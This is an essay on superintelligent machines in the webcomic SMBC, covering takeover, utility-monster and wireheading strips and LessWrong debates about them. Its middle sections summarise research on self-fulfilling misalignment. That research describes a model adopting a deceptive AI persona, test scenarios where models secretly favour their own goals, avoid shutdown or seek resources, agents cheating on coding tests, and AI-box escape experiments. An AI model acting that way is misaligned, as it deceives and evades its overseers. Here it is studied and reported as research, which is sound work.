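# Superintelligent machines in Zach Weinersmith's comic SMBC: takeover, kindness and worship

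## Who Zach Weinersmith is and how an SMBC strip works

Zach Weinersmith, born Zachary Weiner in 1982, is an American cartoonist who has drawn the webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC) since 2002. It is a daily comic with jokes about science, philosophy, religion, parenthood and sex. Since about 2010 it has also often featured machines smarter than people. In some strips the machines rebel. In others they carry out an order so literally that everyone suffers, or they turn out kind, or petty, or people start worshipping them. Philosophers and AI researchers seriously debate several of these situations. Some of the jokes stay close to those debates, while others draw more on films about killer robots. Readers of the early takeover strips disagreed over whether Weinersmith understood the risk he was joking about. They couldn't tell from the strips alone, because a cartoonist also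 writes lines for characters he thinks are wrong.

Weinersmith earned a degree in English from Pitzer College in California in 2003, then worked in the film business for about two years and later at a talent agency. SMBC began in January 2002 as a story about college students. That September he dropped the students and switched to single-panel gags, which over the years grew into the longer strips he draws now. Around 2006 he went back to university to study physics, partly in search of material, and the comic became nerdier. By 2007 he was making his living from SMBC.

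In the Scales Of Success Podcast's *Mars Myths, Money, and Hard Truths with Zach Weinersmith*, Weinersmith described SMBC as a mixture of science, philosophy and maths humour and plain "stupid jokes", and named Voltaire as someone who could do both. He also had a commercial reason for the mixture. He said a cartoonist who has one hit with a strip about cats or anxiety is often drawing nothing else six months later, and by then is making something anyone could make. The SMBC site, including the page for *Future* (2026), lists the comic's subjects as "life, philosophy, science, mathematics, and dirty jokes".

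Two of Weinersmith's books are relevant here, both written with his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith. *Soonish* (2017) surveys ten emerging technologies, including cheap access to space. *A City on Mars* (2023) asks whether people can or should settle other planets, and the way it changed during writing shows how he treats a field full of enthusiasts. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a long-form interview podcast, that the couple began the book expecting that settlement might come soon and that somebody should write about how to govern it. The project took four or five years, and about two years in, they had found so many problems with the usual claims that they reversed their thesis. They then cut about 30% of the manuscript. The finished book argues for waiting, and the couple began calling themselves "space bastards". He has published nothing on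 that scale about AI.

### How a strip works

Each SMBC strip stands alone. Few characters return and almost no story carries over, so the robot in one strip has no connection to the robot in the next. Two strips published a month apart can be based on opposite assumptions about what an intelligent machine would want, and the later strip is not a correction of the earlier one.

Most strips come with two extras. The hovertext is a line that appears when the reader's cursor rests on the drawing. The bonus panel, which fans call the "votey", is another drawing behind a red button under the strip. Either may add a second joke or reverse the first. In the hovertext of SMBC's *Paradox* (2026), for instance, somebody hurriedly claims to have sided with the machines well before the machines were about to annihilate us.

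"How AI Reporting Works", a strip published on 9 October 2021, has no takeover in it but shows the parts working together. The next day, Liberman (2021) called it "somewhat unfair, but still funny" in a post of the same name on the linguistics blog Language Log. A commenter, Pau Amma, wrote out every panel for people who use screen readers.

A red-haired man in a maroon polo shirt sits before a computer, a rounded grey box with a short antenna. He says the computer has scanned all of human literature, so it should now make a novel statement about life. It answers with gibberish, and seven more panels of gibberish follow. In the ninth panel the computer says "People like pie", and the man leaps up, shouting "Oh my God!" The tenth panel is a newspaper front page with a headline about machine intelligence comprehending human desires. Under a picture of the computer, its inventor predicts that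 it will change everything.

The newspaper's reader hears only about the one success, after the comic's reader has watched eight failures. The main joke is therefore about selective reporting, and it would work as well with a psychic in place of the computer. Another commenter on Language Log made roughly that connection by comparing the strip to a Monty Python sketch about horoscopes. According to a third commenter, who corrected the details, the horoscope in the sketch describes a scaly creature up to thirty feet long that wears spectacles, and the listener is impressed by the part about the spectacles.

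Liberman did not explain what was unfair about the strip, though the first commenter asked. He may have meant that a machine that produces one true sentence after eight failures could still be news if last year's machine produced none. The hovertext is a joke about this defence: "I've been told we're now down to only 4 gibberish panels." Halving the failures would be real progress, but it would also be a ridiculous thing to boast about.

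In the bonus panel, the computer, now alone, gloats that the fools have not realised how many of its coherent phrases it lifted word for word from its training data, the text from which it learned. The man had asked for a *novel* statement, so even the pie, the one good answer, may be a copy. The computer acts like a film villain, but its secret is that it can do less than people think. Someone who read only the ten main panels would get a joke about newspapers and miss the one about the machine.

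Many people see only the main panels. Weinersmith said on the Scales Of Success Podcast that more people now see his comics each day than ever, but that much of this is passive reading in endless feeds. He complained that social media removes a work's source and anything else its maker attaches to it. A strip reposted as a bare image loses its hovertext and bonus panel, so two people arguing online about what it meant may have read different versions.

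The most reliable place to read the strips is the SMBC site, which has an archive going back to September 2002, shows both extras and groups some strips under the tag "ai". GoComics, a commercial comics portal, also carries the comic. SMBC Wiki, a fan site, is useful for searching because it has the text of many strips, but a program extracted much of that text from the images, and the wiki carries a warning about errors.

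SMBC Wiki's *Robot-horror* shows the kinds of problems to expect in a transcript. In the strip, from March 2015, a human and a robot compare their horror films. The robots' version is about machines that lose their empathy with all life in the universe and then their connection to the cloud, so that if the onboard processor dies, they simply "cease to 8e [sic]". The transcript also puts an answer ("Bad") above its question and doesn't name the speakers. This makes the bonus panel unclear, because its whole text is a note to self to kill them all. A reader can guess that the robot is speaking, but would need the drawing to check.

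### Four terms

A *superintelligence* is a machine far better than any human at nearly all mental work. A chess program does not qualify because it beats people only at chess. A film robot that is strong and hostile but no smarter than the hero does not qualify either.

The *singularity* is an imagined point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. The usual reasoning is that a machine better than humans at designing machines will build a successor that is better still, and so on, each round perhaps quicker than the last. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to popularise the word in the 1990s.

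*Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue what people intend or value. This is harder than getting the AI to obey, because an instruction can leave out most of what the person giving it cares about.

*Friendly AI* is an older name, from the circle around the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a superintelligence built to be good for humanity. "Friendly" doesn't refer to manners here, so a charming machine that ruins everyone's life is unfriendly.

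### What Weinersmith has said about AI

At the 2017 Texas Book Festival, Weinersmith let his audience choose between asking him questions and hearing about robots, and they shouted for robots. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Texas Book Festival 2017* (2017), he explained that *Soonish* does not go into artificial intelligence specifically, though he and Kelly had found a wide body of research on how humans and robots interact.

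He said much more in May 2024, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. She asked whether AI systems at least as capable as human scientists, running in perhaps millions of copies, might solve the problems of living on Mars far sooner than *A City on Mars* supposes. He said he was excited about AI and agreed in principle that if everything is going to change completely within 20 years, some of what the book says is wrong. For example, simulated drug trials might reveal a way to stop bone and muscle loss in low gravity, though he doubted that anyone could ethically give such a drug to pregnant women on the basis of a simulation. He said AI had become so weird in the last few years that he no longer felt he had "any kind of prediction capacity" for the next five years, at least for language models.

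He did not accept that better technology makes Mars a good insurance policy against catastrophe. AI might help to build a faster rocket, but a faster rocket is also more dangerous. Anything moving at three kilometres a second strikes with about the energy of its own weight in TNT, and that energy grows with the square of the speed. He also cited the lowest estimate he had found for a self-sufficient settlement, 100,000 people, which already assumed big advances in AI robotics. If every settler could have the equivalent of a hundred robot butlers, people on Earth could have them too. In that case, he said, he would stay at home and walk in his orchard while the robots fanned him and fed him cupcakes. He added that anyone tempted by that future should first make sure that humanity gets through the next few decades.

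Rodriguez also raised the idea of sending digital minds into space instead of people. Weinersmith said he had not thought much about it. He doubted that humans "made of meat" would ever reach another star, except as the pets of some future intelligence. He did not know whether filling the universe with more minds would be good, but said they might just be nice and treat one another well. This is about as close as he comes in the interview to discussing what a superintelligence would want, and he leaves the question open.

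He was more definite about regulation, which he compared to space law. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for space partly because their own nuclear tests there had frightened them. He wondered whether, similarly, nobody would write rules for AI until a robot had started killing people. But he also thought it was a mistake to regulate before anyone knows what needs regulating, and supposed that the right time was somewhere in between.

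His hopes were mostly economic. He calls himself an "econ dork", and he was most excited by the chance that AI might end the slump in productivity growth that he dates to about 2008, though he did not think it had done so yet. He said the difference between growth of 1.5% a year and 3% is tremendous. Productivity doubles in about 47 years at the lower rate and about 23 at the higher one. As an artist he found it "a little creepy" to watch AI close in on his career, though he said he might spend more time with his roses if it put him out of work. He told the listeners that it was coming for them too.

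In these exchanges, he never estimates the odds of an AI catastrophe or explains how one might happen. The closest he comes is a joke that robots will do all the jobs people do not want until they kill us. He made it in the last minutes of a three-hour conversation that was mostly about space, and it is weak evidence of what he expects.

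## The singularity and robot rebellion, 2010 to 2011

Some of the closest readers of Weinersmith's early strips about superintelligence were on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They enjoyed SMBC and checked it for mistakes. Many also followed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research group Yudkowsky had co-founded, which held that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to make it friendly.

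In October 2010 a member opened *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist*, a thread for collecting mentions of the singularity in popular culture, and gave public relations as the reason. One comment lists dozens of SMBC strips by number, with a few words on the idea each one touches. The ideas include immortality, simulated worlds and prediction markets, and the commenter notes where Weinersmith seems to have got free will or quantum entanglement wrong.

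### Three strips

LessWrong readers were holding the comic to this standard as early as January 2010. By the 18th of that month, somebody had posted *Comic about the Singularity*, a short post linking to that day's strip, which was about life after the singularity. The poster liked SMBC but remarked that "the author hasn't read the proper Eliezer essay(s)". These were probably Yudkowsky's 2008 and 2009 pieces on "fun theory", which ask what people would have left to enjoy once machines could solve all their problems. Nobody in the thread described the panels, so the thread doesn't record the joke that prompted the complaint. Another reader called the strip "quite (half unintentionally) insightful". Much of the remaining discussion was about whether a comic deserved its own post.

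The rebellion strip came a year later. It is number 2124 in the zeitgeist thread's list and should have appeared on 14 January 2011, since SMBC Wiki dates number 2138 to 28 January and Weinersmith was publishing a strip a day. This account of its plot relies on readers who argued about it in *Another uninformed perspective on risks from AI (humor)*, a LessWrong thread from the same days. As one of them understood it, people in the strip assume that AIs will be hostile, and the assumption makes the AIs hostile. Another LessWrong post, apparently about the same strip, was titled "SMBC self-fulfilling prophecy". In the zeitgeist list's stranger reading, the revolt also looks like humanity's fault, but somebody running our world as a simulation steps in to cause it and make it look that way.

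The strip may also have appeared on Singularity Weblog. On 16 January, Socrates (2011) shared a cartoon there in *Change of Plans*, a post whose full title includes "Kill All Humans". He said he had read the cartoon a dozen times and still laughed at it, and he introduced it by citing the popular belief that a machine will most likely exterminate us as soon as it becomes sentient. The post's date and title fit the strip, but Socrates did not say who drew the cartoon. He also wrote that it had been circulating "for a while", which would be odd for a strip two days old.

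"A Short History of Tool Use", number 2460, has four pictures:

1. A human applies a wrench to a rock.
2. A human applies a chain of interlinked wrenches to a tower.
3. A human applies a chain of interlinked wrenches to their own head.
4. The chain of wrenches closes into a loop, and there is no human.

A message under the red button places Reddit, the discussion site, somewhere between 2 and 3. Presumably Reddit does something to the heads of its users, though perhaps not what a wrench is for. The strip dates from about 16 December 2011, going by SMBC Wiki's *2012-03-18*, the page for number 2553. (The counting looks safe. Between the two strips that the wiki dates, 415 numbers went by in 415 days.)

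One reader doubted that anyone new to the idea of self-improving AI would understand the strip, but it illustrates the idea compactly. For most of history, people have used tools to act on the world and to make better tools. In the third picture, they work on the mind that designs the tools. In the fourth, the tools do the designing, and each improvement goes into the thing that will make the next one. A strip from that January also runs through a history of inventions. Its speaker presents a club, a spear and a bow and arrow as successive ways of putting energy into another man's body. Each of these weapons still has a human user, unlike the loop of wrenches.

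The drawing leaves out speed, on which the argument for a singularity depends. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, an essay that one participant in the rebellion thread recommended, takes that argument from Vinge's short 1993 essay. Suppose a machine needs one year to design its successor, the successor needs six months to design the next machine, and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., never exceeds two years, however many rounds there are. Suppose instead that improvements get harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them, so that every round takes a year. Each machine still designs the next, but there is no intelligence explosion, and the drawing's closed chain of wrenches fits both cases.

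### The argument over the rebellion strip

The person who shared the rebellion strip on LessWrong called it "uninformed" and offered it as a sample of what outsiders think. The poster thought the public already knows that AI might be dangerous, but either does not take the danger seriously or does not see why it would be "the rule rather than an exception". The poster therefore wanted SIAI to explain what the risks are, since telling people that risks exist achieves little.

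The first objection was that Weinersmith was probably not trying to say anything about real futures. The reader who raised it saw the strip as a parody of science-fiction clichés about robot revolts, and thought Weinersmith was smart enough to understand the real issues easily. Another reader suspected that he already knew them. This reader pointed out that writers leave out realism for the sake of plot, humour or brevity, and that it is a bit silly to conclude from this that they are stupid.

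This seems fair to Weinersmith. However, the poster was worried about the audience, and the thread contains a small piece of evidence on that side. One participant had a "highly intelligent" friend who had shared the strip on Facebook as "Reason #217 why the singularity isn't that big of a thing", and wanted a short way to correct him. Somebody suggested "Webcomics aren't real". So at least one clever person had taken a joke about robot revolts as a reason to think less of the singularity, whatever the cartoonist meant by it. (The post had also linked to a blog's copy of the strip without the bonus panel, as another reader complained.)

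One reader offered a different defence, arguing that the strip was well informed. "It's showing the risk of assuming that AIs will be hostile", the reader wrote, adding that this assumption guarantees hostility. Someone asked how it could, since a Friendly AI, in the technical sense, should stay friendly even if most of the world expects the opposite.

The defender replied that people are hostile to dogs they expect to be hostile, and that an AI that puts its own survival above other life will likewise destroy whatever it expects to attack it, so frightened humans make themselves a target. One response was that anybody who has built an AI with those priorities has "pretty much already lost". If it would ever need to destroy us to protect its goals, those goals are not humane, and it will probably wipe us out once it is strong enough, whether or not we threaten it. Another response was that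 nearly every AI will be either too weak to threaten us or too strong for us to threaten. There may be a brief period in which each side could destroy the other, but a rapidly self-improving machine would probably pass through it before we noticed.

Both replies are good objections to the strip's plot if the machine's values are fixed before it learns what people think of it, but they don't account well for a machine that gets its values partly by learning what people think. In 2011, few people on either side had reason to consider that kind of machine.

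### Would a machine made by people resemble them?

The poster's phrase about rule and exception refers to an argument that was common around SIAI. A few months earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had set it out in order to reject it, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). In his reconstruction, somebody builds an advanced AI without a proof that its design is Friendly. The AI then probably makes a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superhuman ability. The resulting mind comes from the "vast majority" of possible designs, which do not fit complex and fragile human values well enough to keep humans happy, or keep them around. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

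A simple calculation can produce a "vast majority" of unsafe minds. If every possible mind is described by a long list of yes-or-no features, and a mind is safe for us only when 20 of them have the right setting, then about one mind in a million is safe (1 in 2^20, or 1,048,576), provided all combinations count equally. One reader of the rebellion thread objected that the argument assumes this way of representing minds, and that another way might lead to very different conclusions. Nobody has shown that minds should be described this way or that all combinations should count equally.

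Another participant objected to the assumption of a random draw, pointing out that most possible computer programs crash or run forever, but the programs people actually use mostly don't. A reader replied that ordinary programs work because people spent a long time debugging them, whereas a mind capable of runaway self-improvement has to be right on the first try. The reader compared this to a game of darts in which hitting the inner bullseye wins big and hitting the ring around it kills everybody. Even if the darts don't land evenly over the board, nobody should throw until they are extremely good.

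The argument then turned to whether one could practise. The sceptic expected engineers to run the machine inside a test harness, a closed environment for trying out software, and to reset it between trials so that it could not learn from them. SIAI's supporters often cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played an imprisoned AI over a text chat and persuaded some of his human guards to let him out. The sceptic found these irrelevant, since nobody builds a test harness out of humans. The reply was that the harness must keep the machine from affecting the world but also let out enough information for people to judge whether the machine is friendly, and that these requirements conflict.

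A reader called SarahC argued that any AI that exists in 2050 will descend from programs that humans wrote, and that humans tend to put something of themselves into what they make. If humans and an alien species both built AIs, she would bet that ours would be a bit more like us. Someone answered that nearly everybody can doodle a recognisable human face but hardly anybody can write down human values, which suggests that values are harder to pass on. Others brought up air bags, planed wood and repaired floorboards, which are all made the way they are because people don't want to get hurt. Someone replied that these examples reflect single values that somebody had thought of in advance. SarahC had meant values as a whole, and she did not claim that resemblance would make the machines safe. One of her critics agreed that human-made AIs might come from a slightly different region of the space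 of minds, but added, "None of that implies safety, as far as I can tell."

Today's language models support SarahC on the narrow point. Developers train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is far from a blind draw. But that writing also includes HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and decades of essays about how an AI might deceive its makers, so a machine that learns to resemble us could also resemble the villains we write about.

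### Language models and stories about hostile AI

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, popularised the term *self-fulfilling misalignment* for this worry in 2025. The worry resembles the defence of the rebellion strip but involves a different cause. On that reading, the machine in the strip learns that people expect the worst of it and concludes that they are dangerous and that it had better strike first. This requires a wish to survive and a forecast of what humans will do. A language model needs neither, because it continues a text in the way its training makes likely. If most AIs in its training text scheme against their makers, it may treat "an AI assistant" as a character who schemes. Reassuring the strip's machine that nobody means it harm might save the humans, but the same reassurance would do little to change a model that is playing a part.

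Early evidence showed that a model can pick up behaviour from descriptions alone. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic also reported that during training one of its Claude 4 models sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because transcripts of that research had got into the training data. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

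Turner nevertheless told Transformer that the hypothesis was "pretty hypothetical". He thought the mechanism was likely real and would matter a great deal if confirmed, but that there was too little research to say how large the problem was. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models is suspiciously close to what people had earlier predicted online. The predictions may have been good, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour.

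Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The models read about 500 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text, followed by a shorter stage of about 50 billion tokens of selected material. Four versions differed only in what they read about AI:

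- an unfiltered model read the web text as it was;
- a filtered model read text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, including evil fictional machines such as HAL, which cost it about 9% of the documents;
- a third model read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs misbehave;
- a fourth read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of artificial documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

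The artificial documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

The team then asked the model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Another AI had written 2,671 of the questions from articles and interviews about AI risk, and the team had produced artificial documents on similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no such documents, so they tested whether an effect would spread.

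| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the artificial documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result closest to the strip is the weakest. Extra stories of bad AI raised misaligned choices by six points, to 51%, on the situations they covered and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise may partly reflect a model with no preference. Filtering had a larger effect, of 14 and 18 points, which is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction about killer robots, so this result doesn't show how much of the harm comes from fiction. The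 good examples had by far the strongest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions.

A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article rejected the idea. He thought fictional and real AIs both misbehave because gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will work this out whatever text it was trained on. The rebellion thread contained a similar idea about machines whose goals are not humane. This may well be true of a powerful planner, but it cannot explain the results of Tice and colleagues, because all four models faced the same tempting options and differed only in their training text.

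Before releasing a model, developers normally post-train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Tice and colleagues did this with all four models and tested them again. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, though other ways of adding such documents did leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

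In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same kind of documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy read 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another read the same number about misbehaving ones, and a third read neither. All three then had heavy training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions the copies still ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations the copies that had read good and bad examples scored similarly, and both scored at least as high as the copy that had read neither. The three did not differ significantly on average across tests in which they acted as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

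These results cast some doubt on the idea of aligning AI with uplifting stories, and they are mildly reassuring about comics that show robot uprisings. OpenAI suggested that documents of either kind may help by making the model more aware of alignment as a topic. It also said that 340 million tokens might have been too few, or might have come too late in training. Tice and colleagues had used about 5.5 billion tokens for each of their two sets of stories, from the start of training.

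The content of the documents may matter too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read artificial documents about a written description of how they should behave, then trained them to behave well. This substantially reduced misconduct in agent tests. Two models given identical behaviour training could also end up with different values, depending on which description they had read about beforehand. The LessWrong reader who said that a Friendly AI should stay friendly whatever people expect was talking about a finished machine, but a language model still in training can get its values partly from a written account of what people expect of it.

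## Machines told to make people happy, 2011 to 2012

The machine in the rebellion strip of January 2011 turns on people because they expect it to. Over the next fifteen months, Weinersmith drew two strips that end terribly even though no one turns on anyone. In one, people agree to every change that ruins them. In the other, a computer does exactly the job its makers gave it, and humanity ends up in chain gangs.

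### Consent at every step

The strip about consent is number 2286. Its date, about 24 June 2011, is estimated by counting back from number 2346, which a forum user called Lethal Interjection (2011) started a thread about on 23 August. The LessWrong post *SMBC: dystopian objective function* presented the strip as showing the horror of having your values modified arbitrarily, although the people in the strip consent each time.

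The post doesn't describe the panels, but its readers' comparisons give some idea of them. One reader recalled a novel, which others identified as Charles Stross's *Glasshouse*, where people earn points for behaving as their ancestors supposedly did. Another thought of reCaptcha and Google Image Labeler, which got the public to transcribe words and label pictures a few at a time. The strip may therefore show people being persuaded by a score or a series of small tasks.

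An *objective function* is the quantity that engineers build a machine to maximize, such as money earned or questions answered correctly. If the quantity is people's satisfaction, a machine can raise it by changing the world to suit people or by changing the people themselves, which may well be easier.

Consent is a weak protection here. Suppose a woman gives her family a weight of 100 in her decisions and refuses any single change that would lower it by more than 2. If a machine asks to lower it by 1 point at a time, she never refuses, and after a hundred requests her family counts for nothing. She would have rejected the full change on the first day, but by the fiftieth request she cares only about half as much, and by the end she no longer has the values that would have made her object.

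Would she be wrong to be content at the end? Readers of the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2019) argued about this under a later SMBC strip. One asked whether rejecting a proposed set of feelings is "just judging that new set by the standards of the current set". Another saw no dilemma, since evolution and circumstance imposed our present wishes on us, and reprogramming only exchanges one kind of control for another. This may be right about where our wishes come from, but it gives the machine no reason to prefer one new set of wishes to another, because if people approve of whatever they have just become, their approval can justify any change.

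The LessWrong poster also recommended Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", calling it chilling. Its narrator loses the ability to feel pleasure and later gets an implant that lets him choose what he enjoys. A reader found the story touching and thought it did a reasonably good job with the feedback loop that arises when you can choose what makes you happy.

### Felix

Comic number 2569 appeared on about 3 April 2012, counting back from SMBC Wiki's *2012-04-15*, the page for number 2581. As LessWrong readers described it, a computer has to maximize human happiness. It finds Felix, for whom each gain in happiness makes the next one bigger, so it makes everybody else serve him. Chain gangs build him pyramids, and by the sixth panel the computer does not allow people to kill themselves. Several readers missed that *felix* is Latin for happy or lucky. The computer has no grudge against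 anyone, unlike whoever promises "malicious compliance" in the hovertext of Weinersmith's *Prompt* (2026).

The idea of handing morality to a calculator comes from utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness or, more generally, the most *utility*. In *The Utilitarian Calculator*, a strip from another philosophy webcomic, Existential Comics, someone asks such a calculator what to do with a time machine, and it recommends going back to kill the first fish that stepped onto land.

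Felix is a version of the *utility monster*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Existential Comics' *In which Peter Singer investigates a basement flood* uses cake as an example. If the monster gets a thousand times as much joy from cake as any human, giving it the cake always produces the most total joy. The same goes for everything else people might want.

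Utilitarians usually expect sharing to increase total happiness, because a meal does more for a hungry person than for a full one. Felix reverses this, because the more he has, the more he gains from the next helping. Suppose a hundred people, including Felix, each have a happiness of 10. Each unit of resources that the computer moves to Felix lowers someone else's happiness by 1 and raises Felix's by 10%.

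| Units moved | Felix | Other 99 people together | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 26 | 980 | 1,006 | 10.1 |
| 25 | 108 | 965 | 1,073 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 1,174 | 940 | 2,114 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 137,806 | 890 | 138,696 | 1,387 |

The first unit leaves total happiness unchanged, since Felix gains 1 and somebody else loses 1. A computer that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to pick him. After 50 units, the total has more than doubled, while the average for the other 99 people has fallen from 10 to about 9.5. The next unit gives Felix another 117 and takes only 1 from someone else. Because each further transfer raises the total, the computer has no reason to stop until the others have nothing left, at which point Felix's happiness is about 10^42.

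The addition that makes everyone serve Felix has the opposite result in another SMBC strip, where Superman must serve everyone. *Enhanced Consequentialism*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog, discusses this Superman, who can do so much good that "every second of quibbling is another dead baby". The post points out that even if Superman may give his own interests somewhat more weight than other people's, they still become negligible in the calculation.

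### Total or average?

The person who shared the Felix strip on LessWrong described the computer as a badly programmed maximiser of average utility. A reader replied that it maximises total utility. The reader was right, because the vertical axis of the graph in the third panel shows average happiness multiplied by population, which is the total.

As long as the population stays the same, maximising the average and maximising the total lead to the same choices. The average in the example is always the total divided by 100, so whatever raises one raises the other. The two goals can require different choices when the computer can change how many people there are. After 50 units, the average is about 21. If the other 99 people disappear and Felix's happiness doesn't depend on them, the average rises to 1,174 while the total falls from 2,114 to 1,174. A computer maximising the average would therefore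 remove them, while one maximising the total would not.

One reader took the ban on suicide as further evidence that the computer maximises total happiness. It is weaker evidence than the axis, because a computer maximising average happiness would also keep people alive if Felix needed them to build pyramids.

Another reader thought that a total maximiser ought to clone Felix. The reply was that, because of compounding, it is better to give all the resources to one Felix than to split them between two. Given 50 units, a single Felix reaches 1,174, but two who get 25 each reach only 108 apiece. This comparison only covers Felixes who both start at 10. If the computer could copy a Felix who is already at 1,174 using few resources, each copy would add another 1,174, and cloning would give the higher total.

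### Why not use a wire?

If the computer's only goal is a large number, building pyramids is an odd way to reach it. A LessWrong reader objected that the computer could shut Felix in an illusion of perfect happiness or stimulate the pleasure centres of his brain directly, and that the strip makes little sense unless something prevents this. Someone else suggested that Felix prefers pyramids built by chain gangs.

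*Wireheading* means producing pleasure or reward directly, without the things that normally cause it. The word probably comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which addicts run an electric current into their brains. One reader disliked the word as jargon for a very old worry, and another proposed "lotus-eating", after the drugged sailors in the *Odyssey*.

Many people who would like to be happy would refuse the wire. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real discovery couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. In his view, scientists want to find something out as well as feel the joy of it, so a computer that counts only joy will miss part of what they want.

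Participants in the thread found it harder to say where wireheading begins. One imagined a musician who plays test songs to a hundred people in brain scanners and keeps whatever activates their reward systems. Is that art or wireheading? The same participant argued that from the genes' point of view, any happiness that doesn't lead to reproduction is a cheat. Somebody answered that whatever his genes might object to, he himself objected to the drugs. This reply seems right. Whether a pleasure bypasses its purpose depends on whose purpose it is, and a song can do this to some degree without being equivalent to a wire in the brain.

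The computer could also alter the slaves, perhaps with a drug that made them happy for Felix. The participant compared this to an anaesthetic, because someone who is going to lose a hand anyway is better off not feeling it. But an anaesthetic doesn't change what the patient wants. A critic pointed out that once the computer can rewrite people's values, it doesn't need Felix, since it could make everybody delighted that the laws of physics keep working.

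Weinersmith went further in a later strip, number 5255. According to SMBC Wiki's rough transcript, a happy face arrives in the sky and offers to optimise humanity for happiness. People accept at once, and one explains, "Basically any change would improve me!" The face has worked out the exact minimum needed for happiness, and Earth becomes copies of the smallest thing that can be happy. In the hovertext, Weinersmith recommends this, perhaps ironically, as a "longterm policy for the universe".

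### Changing the sum

Some readers doubted that the computer could do the sum. People can rank their own choices, but that doesn't give a common unit for comparing one person's pleasure with another's. One suggestion was to put everyone on the same scale, say from 0 for the worst thing that could happen to them to 1 for the best. Felix could then never count for more than one person. But if someone was terrified of spiders, avoiding them would account for most of that person's scale, and cake would barely change their score. The computer would then give them less cake than someone who liked cake just as much but didn't have the phobia. The reader who raised this problem still preferred the scale to a utility monster.

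A cap on happiness is simpler. If nobody can exceed 100, the computer in the worked example stops after 25 units, with Felix at 100, the others at 965 together and the total at 1,065. The computer still takes from 99 people to please one, but it does not enslave them. Somebody else noticed that a ceiling people approach ever more slowly could require giving up one person's unimaginable happiness to move another a tiny step towards an ordinary life, though some people will see that as a merit.

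Commenters at the blog Why Evolution Is True (2015) brought up the strip again while discussing a different SMBC joke about utilitarianism. One suggested maximising the median or the minimum, then warned that each could have its own race to the bottom. The median is easy to abuse because, with a hundred people at 10, the computer can take everything from 49 of them and leave the median at 10. The minimum protects the slaves much better, and a LessWrong reader recommended it for that reason, but it would direct resources to one person who is very hard to please while everybody else waited.

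The commenter at Why Evolution Is True concluded more broadly that the mistake is to have a philosopher-king impose happiness without asking people what they want. An opponent replied that people are happier when they are free, so a utilitarian would protect freedom. That reply is fair for ordinary governments, but it fails in Felix's world, where his gains outweigh any misery that slavery causes.

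Others denied that Felix was far-fetched. "Swap happiness for money and you get the current system of economics", wrote one, and money does compound. A LessWrong reader thought of divine kings, whose subjects believed that luxuries were not for the likes of them. Another tried to work out whether tourism had justified the real pyramids. Starting with one visitor in 140 BC and rising steadily to 6 million a year, he got 6.45 billion visitors for 6.9 million builders, or about 935 each. With exponential growth, which is more plausible, the visitors shrink to about a billion. (He had also read that the Egyptian builders were mostly paid, so they may not have needed justifying.)

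### Torture and dust specks

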